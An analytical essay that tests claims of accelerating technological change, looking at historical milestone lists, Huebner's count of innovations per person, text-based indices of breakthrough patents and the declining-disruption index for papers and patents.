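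In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a historian making such a list in 1525. Printing came to Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the next ones would last 12, 6 and 3 years, and the dates would converge around 1540.

In *A Cute Gimmick* (Technology Liberation Front, 2006), a blogger made a similar list for 1906: the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railway (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). On average, each invention is 2.06 times as far from 1906 as the next, close to the ratio of 2.1 in Modis's list. The blogger also objected that one version of Kurzweil's chart combines the telephone, electricity and radio into a single event. If they had been plotted as separate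 events about 15 years apart, the chart would not have shown a straight line.

Schmidhuber had made a halving list himself, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. It starts with modern humans leaving Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, then puts a turning point at 256 lifetimes, 128, 64 and so on. He allowed errors of about 10 percent in the dates and put several developments under each one. The entry for eight lifetimes, or 1400, includes the Mongol Empire, the Renaissance and the Reformation, although the first and last are three centuries apart. He advised readers to treat the list with caution because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the convergence.

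His alternative explanation is that people and societies give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. They give the period from four to eight lifetimes ago about as much memory as the period from two to four, so they remember only the most important events of the older period. This would produce de Vries's even spacing without any list maker intending it.

### Independent lists that agree

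Korotayev was sceptical of these lists too, until he compared Modis's with Panov's. Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions". It starts with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and includes the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first cities, the start of the Middle Ages and the information revolution of 1950. It ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The two men did not know of each other's work, and their original source lists had no title in common. Panov relied mostly on Russian scholarship and Modis entirely on publications in English. Yet the fitted curves are almost the same:

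| List | Constant | Exponent of the time remaining | End date | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev takes this as evidence of a real law. But the lists differ in which events they include. The origin of life is the only milestone to which Modis and Panov give more or less the same name and date. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev calls the correlation between them "really weak". For example, Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, and Panov includes neither. If two people choose different events and still get the same curve, the curve probably comes from something other than the events. Two list makers who both fill a logarithmic timeline evenly would get an exponent close to 1 and an end date not far from their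 own time, whichever events they chose.

The two lists could be sampling one underlying process at different points. Old lists would help test this. If the pattern reflects a real law, a list from 1500 or 1900 should also point to roughly 2029, but if it reflects a habit of list makers, the list should point to its maker's own time. Schmidhuber's historian and the list for 1906 are imaginary, but Wallace's list of 1898 is real. On Korotayev's curve, the nineteenth century up to 1898 should contain about one in eight of all milestones since the beginning of agriculture, but Wallace placed 24 of his 39 there. This is only one list, and he meant it as praise of his own century, but it is weighted toward the year in which he wrote it.

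Researchers also agree less on a date than it seems. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, wrote that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently found a turning point near the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev replied that neither Graeme Snooks, the Australian, nor Kurzweil had calculated a singularity date. Panov had, but he got 2004, or 2064 when he used only the human part of his list. The same list gives 2004, 2027 or 2064, depending on the method and the starting point.

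In his chapter *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020), Korotayev discusses the Weber–Fechner law, a rule in psychology that the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its actual strength. He accepts that this bias in perception can produce a hyperbolic series of milestones, but concludes that the pattern in these two lists comes mainly from a real acceleration. Both causes give the same curve, so a close fit is no reason to prefer one of them. He needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, and the best he has is the growth of the world's population.

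### More people, more milestones

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reported that the world's population had followed a hyperbola since the year 1. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Korotayev writes it as 215 billion divided by the number of years left until 2027, the same form as his curve for milestones. He explains the match by a feedback loop in which more people make more inventions, and the inventions allow the Earth to feed still more people.

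De Vries made a simpler version of this argument in an earlier post, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006). He plotted the rate of Modis's milestones over the last two thousand years alongside world population and found that the two lines had about the same slope, so the ratio between them was roughly constant, at the value in his title. (Dividing Korotayev's two curves gives about one per century per billion, but the argument depends only on the ratio being steady.) If this is right, people today are no more inventive than people in Roman times, and breakthroughs come faster only because there are more of us. Slower population growth should then slow the acceleration, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil expects.

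Population can't account for the milestones before there were people, so de Vries attributed those to selection by list makers. He suspected that both causes contributed in the last two thousand years, population more than selection, but thought the data might be too sparse to justify separating them.

Korotayev also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that population multiplied by 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The gaps between the revolutions shrank by a similar factor. Korotayev (2022) still presented this match as a regularity, but it follows from arithmetic. If population is inversely proportional to the time left until 2027, it multiplies by 2.7 whenever that time shrinks by a factor of 2.7, which is about how much it shrinks from each of Panov's revolutions to the next. Any other set of events with the same spacing would give a similar result.

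### Modis's case for an S-curve

Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In his 2012 chapter he argues that nothing grows exponentially for long. Growth in nature follows an S-curve, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still possible. The curve looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling. He gives American oil production, transistors per chip and world population as examples.

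An S-curve that has reached 13 percent of its ceiling differs from the matching exponential by about 15 percent, which is enough to notice. From this and his examples, Modis estimates that a trend that is beginning to transform society has at most about fourteen times its present level still ahead of it. But an S-curve far below its ceiling looks exponential, so we can't estimate the ceiling from a trend that hasn't started to bend. His estimate assumes that the trend has reached what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, and Modis himself points out that exponential curves have no knee.

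Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to his 28 milestones. The exponential predicted the next milestone in 2009, a new one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. The S-curve predicted the next three milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The S-curve fitted slightly better, but Modis called that a weak argument. He relied more on the fact that by 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for the milestone the exponential had predicted for 2009.

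He ended the chapter by questioning the whole exercise. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

### The 2025 update

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeated the analysis for human history only. He combined Sagan's calendar, Boyer's 25 milestones, 25 he had written with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists suggested one or two additions each. He again sorted the resulting 128 milestones into bins that widen into the past and merged them into 14. The first is the domestication of fire, now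 dated to 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000, and the last is artificial intelligence in 2023.

He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important, which gives

complexity added = I / (years to the next milestone)

where I is the same constant for every milestone. With I set to 1, his dates give the following values for some of them:

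| Milestone | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 433,333 | 0.000002 |
| Agriculture and first cities | 5,422 | 0.0002 |
| Renaissance and printing | 311 | 0.0032 |
| Industrial Revolution | 127 | 0.0079 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 55 | 0.0182 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA structure, transistor | 44 | 0.0227 |
| Internet, human genome | 28 | 0.0357 |

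Modis fitted these values with a bell-shaped curve, which describes the growth rate of an S-curve. The curve peaks around 2016, three-quarters of the way from the Internet milestone to the AI milestone. After that, each new milestone should add less complexity than the last, and the gaps between milestones should lengthen, with the next three due around 2052, 2092 and 2163. When he repeated the fit with only the 56 entries that his sources had mentioned at least twice, he got 2050, 2085 and 2142.

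The results depend mostly on the equal-importance assumption, which converts dates into amounts of complexity using no other information about the events. It implies that the Internet and the genome added 194 times as much complexity as agriculture and the first cities, and over four times as much as the Industrial Revolution. The study does not test these ratios against an outside measure, such as the number of occupations or the amount of energy people used.

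His own data cast doubt on whether the milestones are equal. The modern physics milestone combines 19 entries, including electricity, radio, the aeroplane and the First World War, while some milestones have only one. The results also depend on how he groups and dates events. If he had separated nuclear energy in 1945 from the structure of DNA in 1953, the eight-year gap would have given nuclear energy a complexity of 0.125, three and a half times the Internet's value, and complexity would have peaked in the 1940s. Dating AI to 2012 instead of 2023 would raise the Internet's value by about 65 percent.

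The downturn is also purely a forecast. Every gap in the list is shorter than the one before, so the complexity values have risen at every step. Modis infers a peak because the last two gaps shrank by factors of only 1.25 and 1.6, when the average had been about 2.5. He acknowledges that the milestones before the Renaissance have almost no influence on the bell shape, so that shape depends on about five points.

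In the earlier study, the peak was in the mid-1990s. It is now about twenty years later, roughly as we would expect if list makers always find the most change in their own time. Modis is struck that the peak falls within the lifetime of the baby boomers and suggests they may have helped cause it, but a bias toward recent events would also put it there.

He reprints his old doubt about Facebook and replies that the most important milestones since the Renaissance are unlikely to be forgotten. However, the entry for 2023 is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", so social media, which he had used as an example of passing importance, is now part of a milestone.

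### Korotayev's slowdown

Korotayev doesn't expect infinite progress in 2029 either. In the 2018 article he argued that the end date of a hyperbola marks roughly when the old pattern must break down. His example is population, which left von Foerster's curve in the early 1970s, decades before the predicted infinity, and has grown more slowly since. He thought technological change had begun to slow in the same way, and cited other evidence of a decline, including Jonathan Huebner's counts of innovations per person.

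Modis's newer list gives this reading some support. Taken literally, Korotayev's curve puts milestones after the Internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis lists only one, in 2023. However, a list maker who merges events into clusters will rarely record two milestones within four years, so a shortfall near the end date would appear whether or not progress had slowed. The slowdown in population growth is well documented, and it matters for technology to the extent that more people produce more breakthroughs.

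Korotayev repeated the slowdown reading in 2022, but a later article he co-wrote has a different emphasis. *The World Is on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity* (Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, 2025) gives a probability close to one for human-level AI by 2027–2029 and for a fundamental change in how humanity evolves. Korotayev had earlier used the same dates as evidence that change was about to slow down.

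## Breakthroughs per year and per person

Only a handful of Modis's 28 milestones are from the last two centuries, too few to compare the nineteenth century with the twentieth. A chronology with thousands of entries makes that comparison possible. The best-known count of this kind is *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), which concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 and "is now rapidly declining".

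Huebner took his events from Bunch and Hellemans's *The History of Science and Technology* (2004). The book lists 8,583 events, and he used the 7,198 from the mid-fifteenth century onward. He divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and called the result the rate of innovation. This rate falls whenever population grows faster than the yearly number of events.

Plotted by decade, the series peaks in the late seventeenth century, when Isaac Newton was at work, reaches its highest point in the decade around 1845, and dips during both world wars. The year 1873 is the top of a smooth curve that Huebner fitted to the data, so it doesn't mark a particular burst of invention.

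### The bell curve

Huebner compared two models. If technology has no limit, each invention gives people more to build on, so the rate per person should grow exponentially. If it has a limit, the rate should rise at first, peak halfway to the limit and then fall toward zero, which gives a bell curve. He had an economic limit in mind. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from coast to coast, for example, but it would never earn back its cost. He also thought the limit might lie in the human brain.

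With a constant population, his model is an ordinary bell curve. A larger population makes the bell taller and narrower, because more people use up the possible inventions sooner. If r is the number of events per year per billion people, P the population in billions and t the year, his fitted equation is:

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Doubling the population makes the bell curve about 24 percent taller and narrower by the same factor. If the population had stayed constant, the curve would have peaked in 1832, but population growth moves the peak to 1873.

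Multiplying r by P gives the number of events per year, and summing this over all time gives the total number of inventions that the economy will ever allow. By this calculation, the world had reached 85 percent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 90 percent in 2018. That leaves only about 1,300 more events, roughly as many as the curve gives for the last third of the twentieth century.

### The same list, rising and falling

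The paper gives the constants but not the yearly totals they imply. With rounded population figures, the equation gives:

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year | Events per year per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.9 | 13 | 14 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 23 | 16 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 26 | 16 |
| 1950 | 2.55 | 33 | 13 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 41 | 9 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 36 | 6 |

Between 1873 and 2000, the number of events per year rose by about 60 percent, while the number per person fell by about 63 percent. Both figures come from the same events and the same curve.

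As with Gilfillan's figures, the yearly total is what matters for how fast the world changes, because a larger population doesn't make penicillin cure fewer infections. The rate per person measures how productive people are at inventing.

Later writers sometimes overlook the difference between breakthroughs per year and breakthroughs per person. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023), for example, cites Huebner as finding that breakthrough inventions declined over time, but doesn't mention that he divided by population. On his curve, the number of events per year kept rising until about 1980.

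Kurzweil's claim is about how fast the world changes, so the yearly total is the fairer test. The curve gives about 1,900 events for the nineteenth century and 3,400 for the twentieth. That is an acceleration by a factor of 1.8, but doubling every ten years would require a factor of 1,024. An event in 2000 would have to matter hundreds of times as much as one in 1900 to make up the difference.

Other denominators give still other answers. Huebner notes that between 1900 and 2000 average income grew 9.6-fold and population 3.8-fold. Applied to his curve, these figures give:

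| Events per year divided by | Change, 1900–2000 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +42% | How fast does the world change? |
| population | −62% | How inventive is the average person? |
| income per person | −85% | Does invention keep up with living standards? |
| total world income | −96% | How much invention does the world get for its resources? |

Huebner calls his estimate conservative partly because the fall is steeper when measured against income. He makes a similar argument about education, since American spending on it per person grew sixfold in real terms in the second half of the century. But a fall relative to income or schooling is a different measure, so it can't show that he understated the fall per person. It does suggest that invention takes more effort than it used to, which economists test more directly by measuring output per researcher.

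### Who had a chance to invent

World population is a poor guide to the number of possible inventors. Our World in Data's *Talent is everywhere, opportunity is not* (2019) argues that only a small, well-off minority of children gets the chance to develop their talent. If population grows mainly where few people have that chance, the world's rate of innovation per person falls even if nobody becomes less inventive. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) interprets Huebner's result as a decline in the share of the world's people who produce innovations.

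As a made-up example, suppose that practically all the events came from countries with 400 million people in 1873 and 1.2 billion in 2000. The rate in those countries would have fallen from about 57 events per year per billion people to about 30, a drop of a little under half. The drop for the world was 63 percent, so the choice of population would explain only part of the decline.

Huebner acknowledged the problem, so he also counted American patents per American. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes another check. The researcher Michael Woodley divided Bunch and Hellemans's events by the population of developed countries only, and the result still correlated with Huebner's series.

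Schooling, by contrast, may have made the number of possible inventors grow faster than the population, since a larger share of people could read in 2000 than in 1873. The blogger Karnofsky, in *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, tried to allow for this with an "effective population", estimated from literacy, urbanisation, poverty and university degrees. He applied it to Charles Murray's data on acclaimed scientists and artists between 1400 and 1950. The number of acclaimed scientists rose, both in total and per inhabitant of the countries covered, but fell per member of the effective population.

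### What the chronology includes

Huebner's second reason for calling his estimate conservative is that many recent entries describe small improvements. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, but Huebner thought one could argue that only the first mission demonstrated new technology. Few list makers would give 37 entries to the voyages of one early steamship, so this is another case of the splitting problem.

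The shuttle entries alone hardly matter, because they are only about 4 percent of the events the curve gives for those years. But if many other recent entries are equally minor, the fall per person was steeper than he reported, and the yearly total may not have risen at all. To cancel the rise since 1873, we would have to remove 38 percent of the events in 2000 and none in 1873.

Recognition lag has the opposite effect, since the chronology came out in 2004. But for the rate per person in 2000 to match that of 1873, the year would need 99 events instead of 36, which means Bunch and Hellemans must have missed nearly two-thirds of them. That seems too many for the lag alone to explain.

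The decline before 1950 is the most reliable part, since historians had over fifty years to assess those inventions. By 1950 the curve had fallen only about a fifth from its peak. Most of the fall came later, when the population was growing fastest and historians had recognized the smallest share of breakthroughs.

A book's limited length could also produce a decline in the rate per person, because a history can't keep cutting older entries to make room for newer ones. If it gave every decade of the twentieth century the same number of entries, population growth alone would make the rate fall by 73 percent between 1900 and 2000, compared with the 62 percent fall in Huebner's curve.

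### Progress under the hood

John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed much of modern progress. He argued that innovation increasingly happens "under the hood", in computing processes that people no longer notice (Adler, 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*). A great deal of computation goes into a modern car's design, its supply chain and the factory that builds it, even though the car may look like a modest improvement on an old one. Smart also suggested that people may lose interest in new technology once it has met their basic needs (review quoted in stbalbach, 2005, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*).

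Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice an innovation, "then it is probably a minor event". But chroniclers overlooked penicillin for a decade, and thousands of small improvements can add up to a large one even if none is listed. Smart still needs another measure to show that progress is speeding up, such as the cost or performance of the cars, because chroniclers can't supply evidence of progress they don't see.

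Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection applies at least as strongly to his own milestone charts, which rely on far fewer events and much less precise dates. Modis, Smart and another critic, Joseph Coates, replied to Huebner's paper. In *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?*, Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021) summarise the three replies as arguing, among other things, that nobody can measure innovation objectively and that adjusting for population distorts the results. Kavanagh and colleagues find some merit in these criticisms, but note that Huebner published rebuttals.

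But measuring how productive people are requires some adjustment for population, so the dispute should be about which people to count.

### Where the limit comes from

The claim that technology is 85 percent complete has much weaker support than the claim that the rate per person has fallen. The area under a bell curve is finite, so fitting one to a series that rises and then falls will produce a limit, and the data determine only how high that limit is.

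A falling rate per person is also compatible with endless progress. If the world produced 36 events every year forever while its population kept growing, the rate per person would fall every year, but the total would grow without limit. Huebner's data count against his other model, in which the rate per person grows exponentially, but many possibilities remain besides a bell curve.

One explanation for the apparent decline in breakthroughs per person is that ideas get harder to find, though they don't run out. Karnofsky calls this "innovation as mining" and favours it over a second explanation, that earlier cultures were better at supporting talent. A third is that critics overrate the past. In *Reader reactions and update on Where's Today's Beethoven*, he conceded that he had given this third explanation too little weight, especially for art.

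Huebner compared technology to a tree. He told Adler that people had discovered most of the major branches, such as transport and power generation, and were now filling in the twigs. He and Modis both assumed a limit, but Huebner put the world 85 percent of the way there, while Modis, using an S-curve, put it halfway, where the rate of change peaks.

### Patents per person

Huebner's second data set does not depend on historians' judgement. He divided the number of patents issued to US residents each year by the US population and found that the rate peaked in 1916. The curve looked more like a bell than an exponential, which he took as further evidence of a limit, although he noted an upswing in the 1990s.

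*Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) reports that the rate had fallen to half its peak by 1985 but was back to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. Smart used more recent data from other official tables and got 95 percent.

Patenting has kept growing since then. Brookings' *Patenting Prosperity* (2016) reports that patents per person in the United States were increasing, and Sherwood News' *The innovation acceleration* reports that the patent office granted 352,000 patents in 2020. That figure includes foreign applicants, whom Huebner left out. But even if only four in ten patents went to American residents, the rate was about 425 per million people, higher than in any decade on his graph.

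The patent series therefore no longer has the shape he took as evidence of a limit. But it doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive, because patent law and companies' reasons for patenting have changed so much since 1916.

### Do the lists agree?

Several other counts show a decline per person. City A.M.'s *Innovation alarm bells should not be ignored* says that Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003), which rates people partly by the space that encyclopaedias give them, found a decline per person between 1850 and 1950. Karnofsky found a long rise in science per person in Murray's data, but both findings can be true because a series can rise over five centuries and still fall during the last of them. A count by Gary (1993) shows a roughly fivefold decline over about a hundred years. The count uses an earlier edition of *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* (Asimov,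 1994), a popular history by a single author.

Woodley (2012) compared these series in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, where he wanted to show that changes in inherited intelligence drive innovation. Kaplinski (2013), in slides on Woodley's paper, points out that no IQ data exist for most of the centuries involved, so Woodley had to use a computer model's estimates. The comparisons don't depend on his theory. Huebner's series has a correlation of 0.865 with Murray's and 0.853 with Gary's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

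These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Murray's data run from 1400 to 1950, so only about eight of the 50 decades compared come after 1873. Two series that both rise for four centuries will correlate strongly even if they diverge afterward.

Although Gary's and Huebner's series have a correlation of 0.85, they imply opposite conclusions about whether the world was changing faster or more slowly by the end of the twentieth century. The Adam Smith Institute notes that the population grew almost fourfold while Gary's rate per person fell fivefold, which means that his total number of events per year fell by about a fifth. Huebner's total per year rose by 42 percent over the century.

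Agreement among the lists would be stronger evidence if they were independent. Woodley's recount uses the same chronology as Huebner's, so it tests the choice of population but not the choice of events. Murray, Asimov, and Bunch and Hellemans chose their material separately, but they probably relied on many of the same earlier histories. They also all had limited space and wrote too soon after recent work to judge it well. If the lists share a bias, adding another like them will make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

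Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) made a more useful count, using different rules, in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*. They used a language model to pick out 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia and date each one by when it first worked. Their instructions exclude individual models and versions, so the airplane counts but the Boeing 747 doesn't, which should prevent anything like the 37 shuttle entries. They stopped at 1999 because more recent innovations may not have been recognized yet.

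They found that innovations per person had risen enormously over the very long run. Huebner's curve also rises over the long run, from about 4 events per year per billion people in 1500 to 6 in 2000, so the question is what happened in the twentieth century, and the answer depends on the country. The American rate kept climbing, the British rate stagnated, and the French and German rates fell after the Second World War.

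Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half of its innovations. This supports Modis's reading, because population growth elsewhere can lower the world average of innovations per person even if people in those countries remain just as inventive.

Like Potter's list, this count depends on the choices of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, and the model was instructed to keep an article when in doubt. Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents and found that countries with many innovations per person also had many patent applications per person. But the check covers only 1970 to 1999, so it tests comparisons between countries, not whether the count is consistent between years as far apart as 1850 and 1950.

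## Breakthroughs identified from patents and papers

All the counts so far depend on judgments of what was important, taken from historians, Wikipedia editors or language models. With patents and scientific papers, a computer can instead compare wording and trace citations to estimate which ones changed their field. The two best-known studies of this kind seem to disagree. One finds a wave of breakthrough patents in the United States since the 1980s, while the other finds that patents and papers have become much less likely to break with earlier work.

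### Finding breakthrough patents from their wording

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues analysed the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that a breakthrough patent should differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, because later inventors build on it.

Earlier researchers had mostly counted a patent's citations from later patents, but the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. A patent that a five-year-old obtained in 2002 for a method of swinging on a swing had eleven, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins.

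To see how the text method works, imagine an American patent of 1885 for an air-filled tyre. Leaving out common words such as "the", its text has 1,000 words, including "pneumatic" 20 times and "wheel" 40 times. The calculation has six steps:

1. Weight each word by its share of the text, multiplied by the logarithm of its rarity in earlier patents. If one earlier patent in a thousand used "pneumatic" and one in ten used "wheel", the weights are 0.02 × ln 1,000 = 0.138 and 0.04 × ln 10 = 0.092. "Pneumatic" counts for more, although it appears half as often.
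2. Compare the weights with those of another patent. The similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights) is 0 if the patents share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. On these two words alone, an earlier patent that mentions only wheels scores 0.55. A later one whose text is 1 percent "pneumatic" and 5 percent "wheel" scores 0.90.
3. Add up the similarities to all patents from the previous five years, then to all patents from the next ten. Suppose the totals are 40 and 200.
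4. Divide the later total by the earlier one, which gives the tyre a ratio of 5. An ordinary wheel patent with totals of 80 and 200 would get 2.5.
5. Subtract the average ratio of all patents issued in the same year. If that average is 2.5, the tyre's score is 2.5 and the ordinary wheel's is 0.
6. Call the patent a breakthrough if its score is in the top 10 percent for all years combined. If the cut-off is 2, the tyre qualifies.

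The index is the number of breakthrough patents each year divided by the US population.

The first two steps measure a word's rarity at the time of the earlier patent in the pair. Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which tens of thousands of later patents repeated. The standard method measures rarity over the whole period, so it would treat the phrase as common and give it little weight in Tesla's patent.

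Kelly and colleagues illustrate the idea with four real patents from the nineteenth century. For each one, they looked for patents filed within five years that had a similarity of at least 0.5:

| Patent | Similar patents before | Similar patents after |
|---|---|---|
| Elias Howe's sewing machine | 0 | 16 |
| Thomas Edison's device for showing moving photographs | 2 | 12 |
| An early telegraph patent of Bell's | 4 | 11 |
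| A cover for petroleum lamps, chosen at random | 7 | 5 |

### How well the scores match other evidence

To test their text method, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 famous patents from online lists. After the adjustment for year, the average famous patent ranked above 78 percent of all patents. Citations, adjusted in the same way, did almost as well, at 75 percent, though some patents had a century or more to accumulate them. The text method also badly underrates some famous patents, placing those for pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Only patents in the top tenth count as breakthroughs, so an average rank of 78 percent means that at least an eighth of the famous patents don't qualify, and probably many more.

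The scores agree fairly well with citations where citation records are good. A patent scoring at the 90th percentile typically gets 1.5 more citations in ten years than one with a median score from the same year, owner and technical class. The median patent gets three citations in that time. The same difference in score goes with a rise of less than half a percent in the patent's market value, estimated from the owner's share price when the patent office grants it. But market value is a poor test of technical importance, because a minor advance can be worth a lot to a company if it keeps competitors out.

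The link to productivity is stronger evidence. Using data since 1948, Kelly and colleagues found that when the index was one standard deviation higher, total factor productivity (output beyond what the measured amounts of labour and capital explain) later grew about half a percentage point faster per year. In their online appendix, they also found that industries with more breakthrough patents had faster productivity growth afterwards. A citation-based index showed no significant relationship of this kind.

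### Three waves since 1840

The index is high from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onward. The first period includes the telephone, electric light and better railways, the second includes plastics and other chemicals, and the third includes computing, genetics and telecommunications. Most of the telephone patents score in the top 1 percent. Penicillin appears in the index through patents on improved ways of producing it, rather than through Fleming's discovery.

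Kelly and colleagues give dates for the waves but don't rank them by size. The latest wave almost certainly has the most breakthroughs in total, because the United States had 5.6 times as many people in 2000 as in 1880. If the peaks were equally high per person, the total number of breakthroughs would have doubled about every 48 years. For it to double every ten years, as Kurzweil's claim would suggest, the rate per person would have to rise about 730-fold between 1880 and 2000. The first two waves would then be too small to see on a graph with an ordinary scale, but all three stand out on Kelly and colleagues' graph.

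The adjustment for year makes it harder to tell whether invention per head was greater in the last wave than in the first. Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score because language changes, words become less novel, and the number of patents grows. They assume that these changes affect all of a year's patents about equally. But the subtraction would also remove a real rise in the importance of the average patent. If every patent in the 1990s scored one point higher because invention had become more fruitful, the index would stay the same.

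The index counts patents that score far above their own year's average. If scores were spread around the average in the same way every year, a tenth of each year's patents would qualify, and the index would rise and fall with patents per person. Patents per person were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, dipped until 1980 and then rose steeply. The peaks of the first two waves therefore came mainly from a larger share of patents qualifying, while the third came at least partly from more patenting.

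Growth in patenting can also add breakthroughs to the count more directly. If the number of patents per year is steady and they stay equally similar to one another, dividing a patent's total similarity to patents from the next ten years by its total similarity to those from the previous five gives an average ratio of 2. If patenting grows by 5 percent a year, the average rises to about 2.9. A patent with a ratio 60 percent above average is then 1.7 points above the average instead of 1.2, so it would pass a cut-off of 1.5 points above average only because people were filing more patents. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within fields, such as the recent rise of software patents.

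The older text is also less reliable, because the text of patents before 1976 comes from scans. When 1,000 of these patents were rescanned with newer software, the average similarity between the old and new versions was 0.96, but one patent in ten scored below 0.90. Scanning errors make a patent look less like its successors, which lowers its ratio, but also less like its predecessors, which raises it. The adjustment for year removes the average effect but can't correct the scores of individual patents, so we can't tell whether bad scans make the early waves look too small or too large.

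When Kelly and colleagues built the index from citations instead, it was far higher after 1980 than in any earlier period. They rejected this version because early citation records are so poor. They also argued, citing the economist Robert Gordon, that inventions from 1850 to 1940 were at least comparable in importance to recent ones. We want to use the index to answer much the same question, so their preference for the text version isn't independent evidence that the early waves were as important as the latest.

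### The disruption index

The sociologist Russell Funk and his colleague Jason Owen-Smith introduced another measure in 2017. Their CD index (for "consolidating" and "disruptive") uses citations to estimate whether a paper or patent replaced the work it built on. If later researchers cite the new paper and no longer bother with its references, the index treats it as disruptive. If they keep citing the references alongside it, it consolidates existing knowledge. The formula is

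CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose ten later papers are relevant, and five cite only the new paper, two cite both, and three cite only the references. The first row of this table gives the score. The other two rows show what happens if a database loses the paper's reference list, or if twenty more papers cite the references.

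| Case | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Reference list missing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twenty more papers cite the references | 5 | 2 | 23 | 0.1 |

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) calculates the disruption index over the five years after publication. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. Important work can also score low. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on viruses that carry RNA earned him a Nobel Prize but scores −0.55, and Google's patent for ranking web pages scores 0.16.

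Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average fell in every broad field. It dropped from 0.52 to 0.04 for social science papers and from 0.36 to zero for physical science papers. Between 1980 and 2010, it fell from 0.30 to 0.06 for computing and communications patents and from 0.38 to 0.03 for drug and medical patents. The steepest falls came early, and the patent averages began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

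These averages don't measure how many breakthroughs there were per year. Park and colleagues also counted the highly disruptive papers and patents and found that their number had stayed nearly constant. The average fell because the number of other papers and patents grew so much. Huebner's figures also depend on what they are divided by, which is the number of people rather than papers. Taken at face value, a constant number of highly disruptive works means steady progress. If the number had doubled every ten years, it would have been about 90 times as high in 2010 as in 1945.

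The two studies of patents seem to disagree about the years after 1980 partly because Kelly and colleagues subtract the yearly average and count the patents far above it, while Park and colleagues report the average. Both can be right if inventors filed more outstanding patents but also many more ordinary ones, which lowered the average.

### Missing reference lists

A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score of 1 if anyone cites it within five years. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the decline to such papers. Park and colleagues' averages included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1, but a bug in the plotting software omitted them from some of the graphs. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers and patents, the decline almost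 disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

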